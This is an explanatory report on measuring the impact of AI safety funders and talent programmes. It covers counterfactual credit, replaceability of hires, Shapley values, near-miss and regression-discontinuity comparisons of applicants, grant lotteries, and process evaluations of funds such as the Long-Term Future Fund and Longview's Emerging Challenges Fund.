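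Even if another funder would have given the engineer the money, the first fund can still claim credit for sparing her the wait. That wait might be short if the other funder were BlueDot. According to the bulletin, BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on a career transition grant, while the Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks.

### Asking grantees

Grantees know better than anyone else what they would have done without the money. A yes-or-no question about whether they would have changed careers without the grant leaves out most of what a funder needs to know and gives applicants a reason to say no. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* tells applicants that the move does not have to be impossible without funding. It asks what the money would change, such as letting them start sooner, work full-time or take a more ambitious path.

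A funder could go further and ask every applicant the following questions before making a decision:

- What will you be doing in six months if we say no?
- Where else have you applied, and do you have a job offer?
- How long could you live on your savings?
- What is the smallest grant that would let you go ahead?
- How likely are you to be working on AI safety in two years, with the grant and without it?

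An evaluator can partly check the first four answers and use them to test the last one. An applicant who gives herself a 5% chance of doing the work without the grant, but has a year's savings and two other applications pending, is probably too pessimistic.

*Grant applications and grand narratives* objects to forms that make people choose between overstating their impact and going unfunded. When its author applied for money to review the literature on stimulants, they felt led by the form to add a plan for a testing protocol they did not want to develop, and they removed it before submitting. A funder can reduce this pressure by keeping these answers from the people who decide on the grant and telling applicants that it does this.

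Asking again two years later avoids some of these problems but creates others. Grantees who are grateful or hope for another grant may give the funder too much credit. Those who have done well may forget how uncertain things looked and conclude that they would have managed anyway. The funder should compare the later answer with the original one and investigate large changes. It can also check what rejected applicants did. If those who gave themselves a 20% chance of moving without money did so 45% of the time, the funder should use 45% for similar grantees.

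### Checking with employers and other funders

A grantee usually does not know who else applied for her job, so only the employer can say much about how replaceable she was. The evaluator can ask the employer whether they would have hired another candidate, how much worse that person would have been, and how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the employer would have hired someone just as good six months later, the grantee's contribution to that post is six months of work.

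Employers may be reluctant to discuss a named employee or a rejected candidate, and they may flatter a funder or training programme that sends them good people. An evaluator can more easily ask about a group, such as how many of the last ten people the employer hired from the programme had a close runner-up. The evaluator can then ask the same question about ten hires from elsewhere, to check whether the employer gives similar answers about all its hires.

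Even a good answer from one employer leaves out what happened to the runner-up. If he took a different AI safety job, he stayed in the field, but he may have displaced someone else who would have been hired for it. This chain of displacement ends when someone leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. The loss to the field is the work of the person at the end of the chain, who may be much less able than the runner-up. Evaluators can rarely trace the chain very far, but the possibility of displacement is a reason not to set r at 100% just because the runner-up was excellent.

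Checking whether other funders supported projects that a grantmaker turned down can help estimate how often its grants displace other funding. GiveWell looked back at mosquito net distributions that one of its recommended charities had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had picked up some of them. In 2018, it estimated that a further distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without the charity. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) also recommends a grant for research into why other funders don't pay for the programmes GiveWell supports.

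An AI safety fund could do the same by listing the applicants it turned down and finding out who funded them instead. This will tend to understate displacement for the people it did fund, since they were presumably more attractive to other funders too. The fund should ask the applicants as well as search public databases, which are incomplete. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's database omits even its grant to Resolution.

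Lightcone Commons may offer a better test, because its algorithm splits the cost when several funders want the same project. In principle, someone with the records could remove one funder, rerun the algorithm and see which of that funder's projects the others would have paid for. This would be much better than guessing, although it assumes that the other funders would have contributed the same amounts.

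### Does the field lack junior researchers or jobs?

Replaceability also depends on the job market. If employers can't find enough qualified people, a new researcher fills a post that would otherwise stay empty, so r is close to zero. If many good candidates compete for every post, r is close to 100%, and the grant mostly changes who gets the job.

The best recent evidence suggests that many talented junior technical researchers are entering the field but that there are too few senior people to supervise them. It comes from interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, which MATS Research, the organisation that runs the MATS fellowship, held in the last quarter of 2025. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations prefer people who can work independently from the start. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but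 couldn't get approval for the posts.

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and reached a similar conclusion. She reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were expected to graduate from research programmes in 2026. She also found shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers, of whom there were only 30 to 60 worldwide. She found no solid evidence for or against the common claim that founders of new organisations are scarce.

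The two findings are not independent, because Żurek relies heavily on material from MATS, including these interviews. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and did fewer interviews about governance work. Żurek also says there is no reliable recent estimate of how many people work in the field. Nobody can calculate r from the 2,000 graduates without knowing the number of openings.

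A large number of applicants doesn't always make the person hired replaceable. If an employer is so selective that only one of 200 applicants meets its standard, it might have left the post empty without her. An employer that had five acceptable candidates and picked the best by a small margin would have lost very little by hiring the second-best. Both employers would tell an interviewer that they get many applications and find hiring difficult, so an evaluator needs to ask about the second-best candidate to tell them apart.

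The difference matters a great deal for the $50,000 grant. In the table, d stays at 40% and a at 50% while the kind of job varies.

| Job | Assumption | Years the fund can claim | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior researcher in a crowded market | r = 90% | 0.15 | $333,000 |
| Junior researcher the employer would struggle to replace | r = 30% | 1.05 | $48,000 |
| Research manager | r = 10% | 1.35 | $37,000 |
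| Research manager whose supervision creates two junior posts | r = 10%, and each year of hers adds two junior years | 4.05 | $12,000 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that a junior's year is worth as much as a manager's and that the two juniors would otherwise have worked outside the field. Experienced people may also need more than $50,000 to give up a well-paid job. Even so, the table supports paying for mentors where funders can find them.

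AI may make this more important. People MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems do more of it. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed. A junior who starts retraining now may look for work just as demand is falling. But employers said they still wanted people who could run experiments quickly. Most of the next mentors will also come from today's juniors, so a funder that stopped supporting juniors entirely could make the shortage worse later.

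### Two funders, one result

Adding up funders' counterfactual impacts can give the wrong total even when each funder has estimated its own impact correctly. Suppose two funders each give the engineer $25,000, she needs the full $50,000, and nobody else would pay. If either had refused, she would not have changed careers, so each can correctly claim the whole result. But together they have changed one career, not two. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that each funder's claim compares the world with one in which that funder alone refused, while their combined impact compares it with one in which both refused.

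Now suppose that either funder would have paid the full $50,000 if the other had refused, and they split the cost only to save money. Then neither can claim any of the result, even though their money produced it.

The **Shapley value** divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It takes every order in which the contributors could have joined, works out how much each one adds on joining, and averages. For two funders, A and B, the Shapley value of A is:

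½ × [value with A alone − value with nobody] + ½ × [value with A and B − value with B alone]

If the engineer's career is worth 100 units, the two cases work out as follows:

| Case | A adds if first | A adds if second | A's Shapley value | A's counterfactual impact | Both funders' counterfactual claims added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both necessary | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
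| Either sufficient | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With more contributors, each one's share of the credit depends on who could have replaced whom. The Long-Term Future Fund, MATS and AI Safety Camp can all claim some part in the founding of Apollo Research. If Apollo needed all three, each gets a third. If it needed the fund's grant and either one of the programmes, the fund gets two-thirds and each programme gets a sixth.

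The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines a post worth 100 units and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation gets credit for 75 units and each applicant for 8.3, whether or not they are hired. The more applicants there are, the more of the credit goes to whoever created the post. If junior researchers are plentiful, this is another argument for funding mentors and jobs.

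### Dividing credit and choosing the next grant

Sempere argues that funders should use Shapley values to make decisions as well as to divide credit. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. A donor who considers only counterfactual impact counts 15 units for the joint project, since it needs them both, and 10 for a separate one. If both donors reason this way, they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Shapley values give each donor 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, which leads them to choose the separate projects.

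Shapley values also assign responsibility for harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model. None has any counterfactual impact, because the other nine would have done the damage anyway, but Shapley values give each a tenth of the blame. An evaluator could divide blame this way among funders that all backed the same harmful campaign.

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it doesn't measure what a funder's own money will change, which the funder needs to know when choosing its next grant. In the table of two cases, the Shapley value is 50 both times, although the funder's money is essential in one and makes no difference in the other. Suppose a fund can support either a project worth 30 units that has a 95% chance of getting the money elsewhere, or a project worth 10 that nobody else will fund. Its money adds an expected 1.5 units to the first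 and 10 to the second. But if the fund treats itself and the likely alternative funder as two contributors who could each have paid for the first project, its Shapley value is 15 for that project and 10 for the second, so it chooses the project where its money adds less.

The example of the two donors is also weaker than it looks. If one donor's choice of the joint project would draw the other away from a separate one, a full counterfactual estimate has to include that effect. Choosing the joint project would then do 5 units of harm, because the world would get 15 units instead of 20. If the other donor has already paid her $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back, completing it adds 15 units, while starting a separate one adds only 10. Dividing the 15 by two would wrongly favour the separate project. A defender of Shapley values can reply that her payment is already fixed,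 so only one donor is still choosing, and the Shapley value of completing the project is the full 15.

The remaining disagreement is about which decisions a funder should treat as fixed. AI safety funders deal with each other every year, so if one always pays to complete projects that others have started, the others have a reason to commit early to their favourite projects and leave it to pay the rest. A funder that expects this might sometimes refuse to complete a project that looks worthwhile on its own.

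Shapley values are also hard to calculate for a real grant. With ten contributors, an evaluator needs to estimate what each of 1,024 possible combinations would have achieved, having observed at most one of them. The answer can also depend on how the evaluator groups contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders. Its cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor, but rises to $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, even though the events are the same. An AI safety funder would face the same problem in deciding whether to count its donor, its grantmaker and its outside adviser as one contributor or three.

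Rough Shapley values are still better than adding up every funder's claims when calculating totals across several funders. For its next grant, a funder should estimate what its money will change, including how other funders will react, and talk to them before deciding. Otherwise, two funders may both refuse because each sees a 90% chance that the other will pay, and the engineer gets no funding. If they decide together, they can treat themselves as a single funder, for which the Shapley value and the counterfactual impact are the same.

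## Comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed

Nobody can see what a grantee would have done without the money, but a funder can find out what happened to similar people who didn't get it. The most similar are its **near-miss applicants**, those it narrowly rejected. Training programmes are well placed to follow them up because they turn away most applicants, usually score each application, and keep everyone's contact details.

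### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed what 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, had published about their results. She used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
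| Outcomes it had chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what their participants would otherwise have done had asked the participants themselves. Some of the most impressive figures had the least supporting evidence. LASR Labs said that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship's figure of 70% (58 of 83) appeared only in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report.

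The audit covers only what is public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never released them. He didn't say whether any of them used a comparison group, and other donors can't learn much from work they can't read. Kidd also doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better than Coefficient's, because judging impact takes detailed technical knowledge and experts still disagree about whether RLHF did good or harm. He later clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team if one existed. His point applies to judging the value of someone's career in AI safety, but counting how many people work in the field takes much less expertise.

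Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes take the scores they already hold, look up admitted and near-miss applicants on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, and compare how many work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publication would be a secondary outcome. Ideally the analysis would use regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in outcomes at the selection cutoff. If there are too few applicants for that, the evaluator can compare the two groups directly. Neither method requires a survey or any change to a current cohort.

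### Two studies that worked without citations

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. Committees ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a cutoff. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
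| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

In the eight years after the first grant, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further grants than the narrow losers. Yet publications, citations and h-index did not jump at the funding cutoff. An evaluator who looked only at citations would have missed the grant's effect on people's careers.

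Winners' success in getting later grants doesn't show that the first grant improved their research. Bol and colleagues think later reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, though winners may also have had more time to write good proposals. An AI safety fellowship could work the same way. If employers treat it as a mark of quality, a near-miss study will show that it helps people get jobs even if it teaches them nothing. Having experts rate both groups' work without knowing who got in would help separate the fellowship's effect on people's work from its effect on their reputation.

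The Dutch effect was also unusually large. Vincent Traag and colleagues repeated the analysis in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using nearly 110,000 applications to six funders. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants, and a programme that compares its alumni with everyone it rejected could easily mistake such differences for its own effect.

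Traag's team also found that near-miss applicants who applied again later had more highly cited work than narrow winners who applied again. This is more likely because rejected people mostly came back only if their research was going well than because rejection had made them better. An AI safety evaluator would get a similar false result by comparing only the people who stayed in the field, so the study has to include everyone who was near the funding cutoff.

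*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a programme that looks more like an AI safety fellowship. It admits about 100 early-stage companies per round and gives each about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. About a fifth of them also get into its entrepreneurship school, which provides mentoring, contacts and monthly progress meetings.

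The researchers had application data for 3,258 start-ups, most of them rejected, but no official records of what became of them, so they searched LinkedIn, Facebook and the business database CB Insights by hand. They also surveyed applicants, but only 9% replied, whereas 72% replied to a later survey of participants. The web searches suggested that 21% of applicants' companies had survived, compared with 62% among those who answered the applicant survey. The two measures differ in timing and method, but the gap is a good reason to prefer public records.

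For start-ups near its cutoff, the school seemed to raise average fundraising from $37,000 to $112,000 and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. Those estimates rest on only 59 start-ups that attended the school, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board. The researchers found no effect from the money and office space alone. However, ranking above the main cutoff raised a start-up's chance of taking part by only 17 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that the money didn't help. MATS could use the same two-step approach, since it selects some of its fellows a second time for an extension.

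### Running the study

Applicants gave a programme their details so it could decide whether to admit them, and using those details to research their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes either ask past applicants for consent or make a documented case that the research is legitimate, replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals.

Asking applicants for consent after the decision can distort the result. Suppose 45% of near-miss applicants have safety jobs, and those who do are twice as likely to agree to take part. The measured rate would then be 62%, which would hide the benefit of a programme that had raised its participants' rate to 60%. A tick box on the application form avoids most of the problem, because people answer before they know the decision.

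The evaluator then has to set the outcomes and the follow-up date, counting from the decision for both groups. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows how much the date matters. Among the fellows it tracked, 26 of 42 from one older cohort had published something after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 from the spring 2026 cohort after about six months.

The study's outcomes and methods should be posted on a dated public page before anyone sees the results. One critic of retrospective studies pointed out that a programme could have an AI model analyse its applicant data, then give the data to an outside researcher only if the answer was favourable. To rule that out, the programme should commit to publication before it runs any analysis.

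The person who decides whether someone has an AI safety job shouldn't know whether that applicant received a grant or narrowly missed. LinkedIn profiles often mention the fellowship, so somebody else has to remove that line first. A second person should classify a sample of the profiles to check that the definition of an AI safety job is clear.

Small programmes will need to pool their data, and the evaluator should compare people within each programme and round before averaging. Otherwise the mix of programmes can create an effect from nothing:

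| Programme | Admitted | Near-misses | Share with safety jobs, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, for experienced researchers | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| B, for beginners | 20 | 100 | 40% |

Neither programme has any effect here, but if the evaluator pools everyone, 73% of the admitted have safety jobs (88 of 120), against 47% of the near-misses (56 of 120). Pooling can still help the evaluator see when someone rejected by one programme got into another. Kairos, which supports people entering the field, is already building a database of participants and job applicants that evaluators could use for this.

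### How many people it takes

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of near-misses with safety jobs and p₂ is the share of participants. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 45% to 60%:

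n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0225 = 170

Regression discontinuity needs several times as many applicants as a simple comparison of group averages. It estimates where each group's trend line meets the cutoff, and a trend line is least certain at its ends. If scores are spread evenly on both sides, the sample has to be four times as large.

| Rise in safety employment | Per group, simple comparison | Per group, regression discontinuity |
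| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% to 50% | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| 45% to 55% | 388 | 1,550 |
| 45% to 60% | 170 | 680 |
| 45% to 65% | 93 | 370 |
| 45% to 75% | 38 | 150 |

Even these numbers are enough only if everyone above the cutoff takes part and nobody below it does. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of taking part by only 50 percentage points, the jump in outcomes is half as large and the sample has to be four times as large. With a 17-point increase, like Start-Up Chile's, the sample would have to be about 35 times as large.

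Most programmes are far too small to do this alone. Thomas-Walters gives cohorts of 12 to 16 people for LASR and 30 for ARENA, which trains people in technical skills. If each round had as many near-misses as participants, LASR would need 11 to 15 rounds to reach 170 people per group, and ARENA would need six.

MATS is now large enough for a better comparison. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors tested or interviewed 519 of them and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist. The waitlisted applicants could serve as the near-miss group. Comparing the 126 with the 63 would detect a 15-point rise only about half the time, but combining two rounds of this size would raise the chance to 79%.

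MATS could also add the 330 people whom mentors tested or interviewed but didn't rank. One round would then have an 85% chance of detecting the rise, but the comparison group would be less similar to those accepted. Reporting the comparison both with and without these 330 people would make sense.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a programme failed. If MATS compared the applicants who received offers in one round with those on the waitlist and found a 5-point difference, the 95% interval would run from about −10 to +20 points. A funder would learn very little from an interval that wide, and certainly couldn't conclude that the effect was zero.

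Regression discontinuity would be hard to use at MATS even with more people, because final decisions there don't follow a single score. MATS used scores from an AI model to select most of the applicants who went forward to the mentors, and the mentors then made the final choices. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the scores of empirical research applicants who reached the mentors. A randomly chosen applicant whom the mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

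There is no hidden cutoff in the scores either. In MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, 28% of applicants in the fifth decile of scores got offers, 16% in the sixth, 26% in the seventh and 38% in the highest. MATS (2026) recommends a firm minimum at about the 30th to 40th percentile of this group because mentors almost never rank anyone from the lowest deciles. Its own data don't really support this reasoning, since 19% of the lowest decile and 30% of the third got offers. A firm minimum would create a real cutoff to study, but if crossing it raised the chance of a place by only 20 percentage points, the sample would have to be 25 times as large as if the cutoff fully determined who got a place. MATS would do better to compare each waitlisted person with someone the same mentor ranked just above them.

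### Are near-misses really similar?

The comparison is fair only if applicants just below the funding cutoff would have done about as well as those just above it with the same funding. That is more believable if selectors can't reliably tell the two groups apart.

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gives some evidence of how much judgments of junior people change over time. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher then rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed at the time and seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8.

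If the changes are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, we can use them to calculate how often the lower-rated of two people will turn out better. This happens 48% of the time when the ratings differ by 0.1 points, 30% when they differ by 1 point, and 6% when they differ by 3 points. So the ratings are close to useless for choosing between two people at the cutoff, as a near-miss study requires, but quite informative about people at opposite ends of the scale.

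This evidence is limited because it comes from one person's meetings, not from applications, and because the senior researcher guessed the early ratings years later. People probably remember their early judgments as more accurate than they were, so the real noise may be greater.

MATS tested its own selection more directly in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which measured how well application information predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, respectively, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. With so few people, chance alone would explain perhaps 5% to 9%, so the 8% may mean nothing. MATS calls detailed ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". Applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in but didn't get better ratings from their mentors.

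These results cover only people who got in. A test that is useless for ranking fellows can still be good at screening out people who would struggle, just as height helps people become professional basketball players but barely predicts which of them is best. The MATS data therefore support comparing fellows with the waitlist much more than comparing them with all 2,077 people who didn't get an offer.

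An evaluator can use the programme's own applicants to test the assumption that selection near the funding line is mostly noise. If it is, people ranked just below the line should do about as well as people ranked slightly lower still. Bol and colleagues found this pattern in the Dutch data, where neighbouring ranks differed in later funding only at the line. Grantees and near-misses should also have had similar experience when they applied. If the near-misses were a little weaker, the study will overstate the programme's effect, and the evaluator should say by roughly how much.

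### What the comparison leaves out

Near-miss studies measure the effect on people near the cutoff, but a programme may exist mainly for others. Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good said that a bootcamp for 15 people is mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to find their own way into the field, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff. She accepts that her design is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

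Suppose a programme's best three grantees would each contribute 10 units of value if they entered the field, and the other 12 would each contribute 2. A study finds that the programme raises the chance of entering by 15 percentage points for applicants near the funding cutoff. If this holds for all 12, the programme adds 3.6 units through them. It adds another 1.5 units if it raises the chances of the best three by 5 points, but 9 units if it raises them by 30. The total could be anywhere from 5.1 to 12.6 units, and the study's result doesn't narrow that range.

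Selectors may not know who the best three are. The two people Chan's senior researcher now rated highest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good selector, by contrast, couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. Both may be right, since it takes years to see how someone's research career turns out but much less time to see how well they do in a bootcamp.

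The same selector pointed out that some cutoffs are absolute standards. ML4Good might admit 15 people because only 15 met its standard, even though it would have taken 25 if more had qualified. The reason for the cutoff doesn't affect the comparison, which needs the 15th and 16th applicants to be similar, and the selector thought they were.

Rejected applicants who join other programmes are a bigger problem, because they shrink the measured difference between the groups. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15% of them compared with 6% of first-timers. If 30% of near-misses later attend an equally good programme, a true effect of 15 points would be measured as 10.5, and the study would need twice as many people to detect it. As with rejected applicants who find other grants, a funder deciding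 whether to pay for one more programme should use the smaller figure, while a funder asking whether such programmes work at all should correct for attendance elsewhere.

Rejection can itself do harm. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS and another programme, REMIX, turned them down, and the Dutch near-misses were much less likely to apply again than the narrow winners. Suppose 50% of both groups would have found safety jobs without the programme. The programme raises its participants' rate to 60%, and rejection lowers the near-misses' rate to 45%. Comparing the two groups will show a 15-point benefit, but participants gained only 10 points, and the other 5 come from the harm to near-misses. Programmes can reduce that harm with little effort by telling people how close they came, which both Bol and Traag recommend to science funders.

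Kidd's own objection was that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, not to bring in people who would never have come. In a MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Asking only whether people have a safety job after 18 months could miss this effect, because the two groups would look identical if fellows typically started in month 6 and near-misses in month 12. The evaluator should instead count months of safety work over the first two years, which would give 18 for the fellows and 12 for the near-misses.

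### Drawing lots

Choosing at random among qualified applicants would remove most doubts about whether the groups are similar. One commenter on the audit, who works in global health, suggested that MATS do this for a single round.

Kidd didn't think it was worth doing. He expects AI as capable as people within a few years, described a constant "wartime mentality", and said that every cohort counts. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. If MATS imposed weaker applicants on them, it would waste its scarcest resource and might lose some mentors. The results would also take 6 to 18 months, and he wasn't sure what MATS would do differently with them.

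The argument about mentors is a good one against randomising a whole cohort. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, it doesn't apply to looking up past applicants, because that doesn't change who gets a place. Looking them up also requires little waiting, because at least 18 months have already passed since programmes accepted or rejected people in 2024.

The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a partial lottery for science grants, in which applications just above and just below the funding line go into a random draw. Strong applicants are still funded automatically, and weak ones are still rejected.

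With 126 places, MATS could admit its 86 strongest applicants and fill the other 40 places by lottery from the next 80. If the better half of those 80 would do 5% more good than the other half, the lottery would lose about 2.4% of the value of those 40 places, or less than 1% of the whole cohort's value. The loss is small because selectors can barely tell these applicants apart. If they can in fact tell them apart well, the loss is larger, but then the ordinary near-miss comparison is biased too.

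The draw would have to respect mentors' choices. One way is to ask each mentor whether they would be equally happy with either of two candidates for their last place, and toss a coin only if the mentor says yes.

People in the discussion disagreed about whether a draw is fair. Some thought it harsh that a top applicant could lose a place at a critical point in their career through bad luck. Others replied that luck already decides many of these cases, and that a programme could announce the draw in advance and give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified. Admitting the clearest candidates without a draw would address most of the concern about top applicants.

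Speed is a bigger problem. At 40 people per group, MATS would need four or five rounds to detect a 15-point rise. It ran or planned three in 2026, so the draws would take about a year and a half, and the follow-up would take about as long again. Somebody who shares Kidd's timelines could reasonably decide that an answer in 2029 or 2030 is too late. If several programmes drew lots at the same time, they could finish the draws within a year, and their past waitlists could provide a rougher answer long before that.

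## Judging the grantmaker when the grants cannot be judged

A lottery or a near-miss study takes years, and neither works for a fund whose grants are all different. A donor who has to choose a funder now can look at how it makes decisions instead. This is called **process evaluation**. The evaluator reads the files a funder kept on past applications and checks several things:

- whether the grantmaker wrote down a theory of change and the case against the grant
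- which experts the grantmaker consulted, and what happened when they disagreed
- whether the grantmaker asked other funders about their plans
- whether anyone later compared the results with what the grantmaker had expected

A careful file doesn't prove that a grant was good, because a grantmaker with poor judgement can fill in a good template. Suppose 90% of good funders keep careful files, but so do 60% of mediocre ones. If a donor thinks a funder is equally likely to be good or mediocre, careful files should raise the donor's confidence that it is good from 50% to only 60%, while careless files should lower it to 20%. Process evaluation is therefore better at ruling funders out than at picking the best one.

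The evaluator should choose the files at random. If only half of a funder's 40 files show careful work, the funder can still hand over six that do, but a random six would all show careful work only 1% of the time. The sample should also include rejected applications, since deciding what to turn down is part of a funder's skill.

### Two funds, ten days each

In 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, evaluated two funds that supported AI safety: the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* puts the time spent at about ten researcher-days per organisation, or two people working for a week, including planning and correspondence.

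Townsend (2023) reports in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that the evaluators read almost the full reasoning for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest had only what Longview had told donors. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations. Only one of the cases they saw was a project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. They were confident that Longview coordinated with other funders, but hadn't checked any detailed examples.

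Two of the files show how much evaluators can establish from this kind of reading. In one, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers about a technical project and made later funding depend on the first year's performance. The evaluators looked for gaps in the argument and found none, but they didn't know the subject, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

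The other grant was several years old, and the evaluators knew the grantee. Longview had made forecasts about the grant but never fully scored them. The evaluators scored them using public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. This is the best evidence in the evaluation because it compares Longview's judgement with what happened, but it covers only one grant.

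Giving What We Can had conflicts of interest in this evaluation. It had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports. It gave up that work partway through the evaluation. Both organisations also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all this, and the report also criticises Giving What We Can for leaving the possible downsides of grants out of the fund's public reports, although Longview's files usually discussed them.

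The comparison came out as follows:

| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical grantee | A larger organisation | An individual or a small, new project |
| Recorded reasoning | Mostly good, but uneven | Needed to be fuller, more varied and better |
| How it decided | Ranked the options, with no fixed bar | Scored applications against a bar |
| Would others have paid? | Often | Less often |
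| Other weakness | One-sided public reports | Slow replies to applicants |

Townsend thought Longview's process needed less improvement, but did not conclude that its grants did more good per dollar. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and planned to split its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them. That was reasonable, but it means that even a clear difference in process didn't help donors choose.

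Giving What We Can also based its recommendation on a lack of known alternatives, and it had not yet looked at a competing fund run by Founders Pledge. One reader later worried that donors would think these funds had received the same scrutiny as GiveWell's charities. The report's author replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, which can mean recommending a fund with less evidence.

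Process evaluation can still lead a funder to improve. In 2023 Giving What We Can (GWWC) declined to recommend a grants programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators. Animal Charity Evaluators changed the programme, and *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* then recommended it.

Both funds that supported AI safety are now closing. Longview Philanthropy's fund has granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since 2022. Longview explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running a public fund takes sustained attention, and that it is better placed to advise major donors. It plans to publish a final report this year.

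Replacing the two recommendations has been slow. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators, its term for both grantmakers and charity reviewers, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. That fund doesn't work on AI safety. Giving What We Can plans more evaluations in early 2027, and the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has agreed to take part. Until then, there is no AI safety fund that Giving What We Can has evaluated and still recommends.

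### Whose track record is it?

The manager who announced the LTFF's closure thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can seems to agree. Its page on the new fund, *Transformative AI Fund*, says the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to it because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different.

A fund can change a great deal under the same name. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, describes five managers giving away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020. By 2023 the fund was paying out several times as much. Sempere's review of its 2018–2019 grants was therefore weak evidence of how well the fund was choosing grants by then.

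Some of a fund's strengths don't depend on who runs it. In 2023 Giving What We Can praised the LTFF for its strong applicants, its basic selection process and its room for more funding. A successor could inherit the applicants, the selection process and the legal host without inheriting the judgement of the people who ran the fund. Longview's fund, by contrast, is closing, but the organisation and its network of advisers remain, so the 2023 findings are still some evidence about its other funds.

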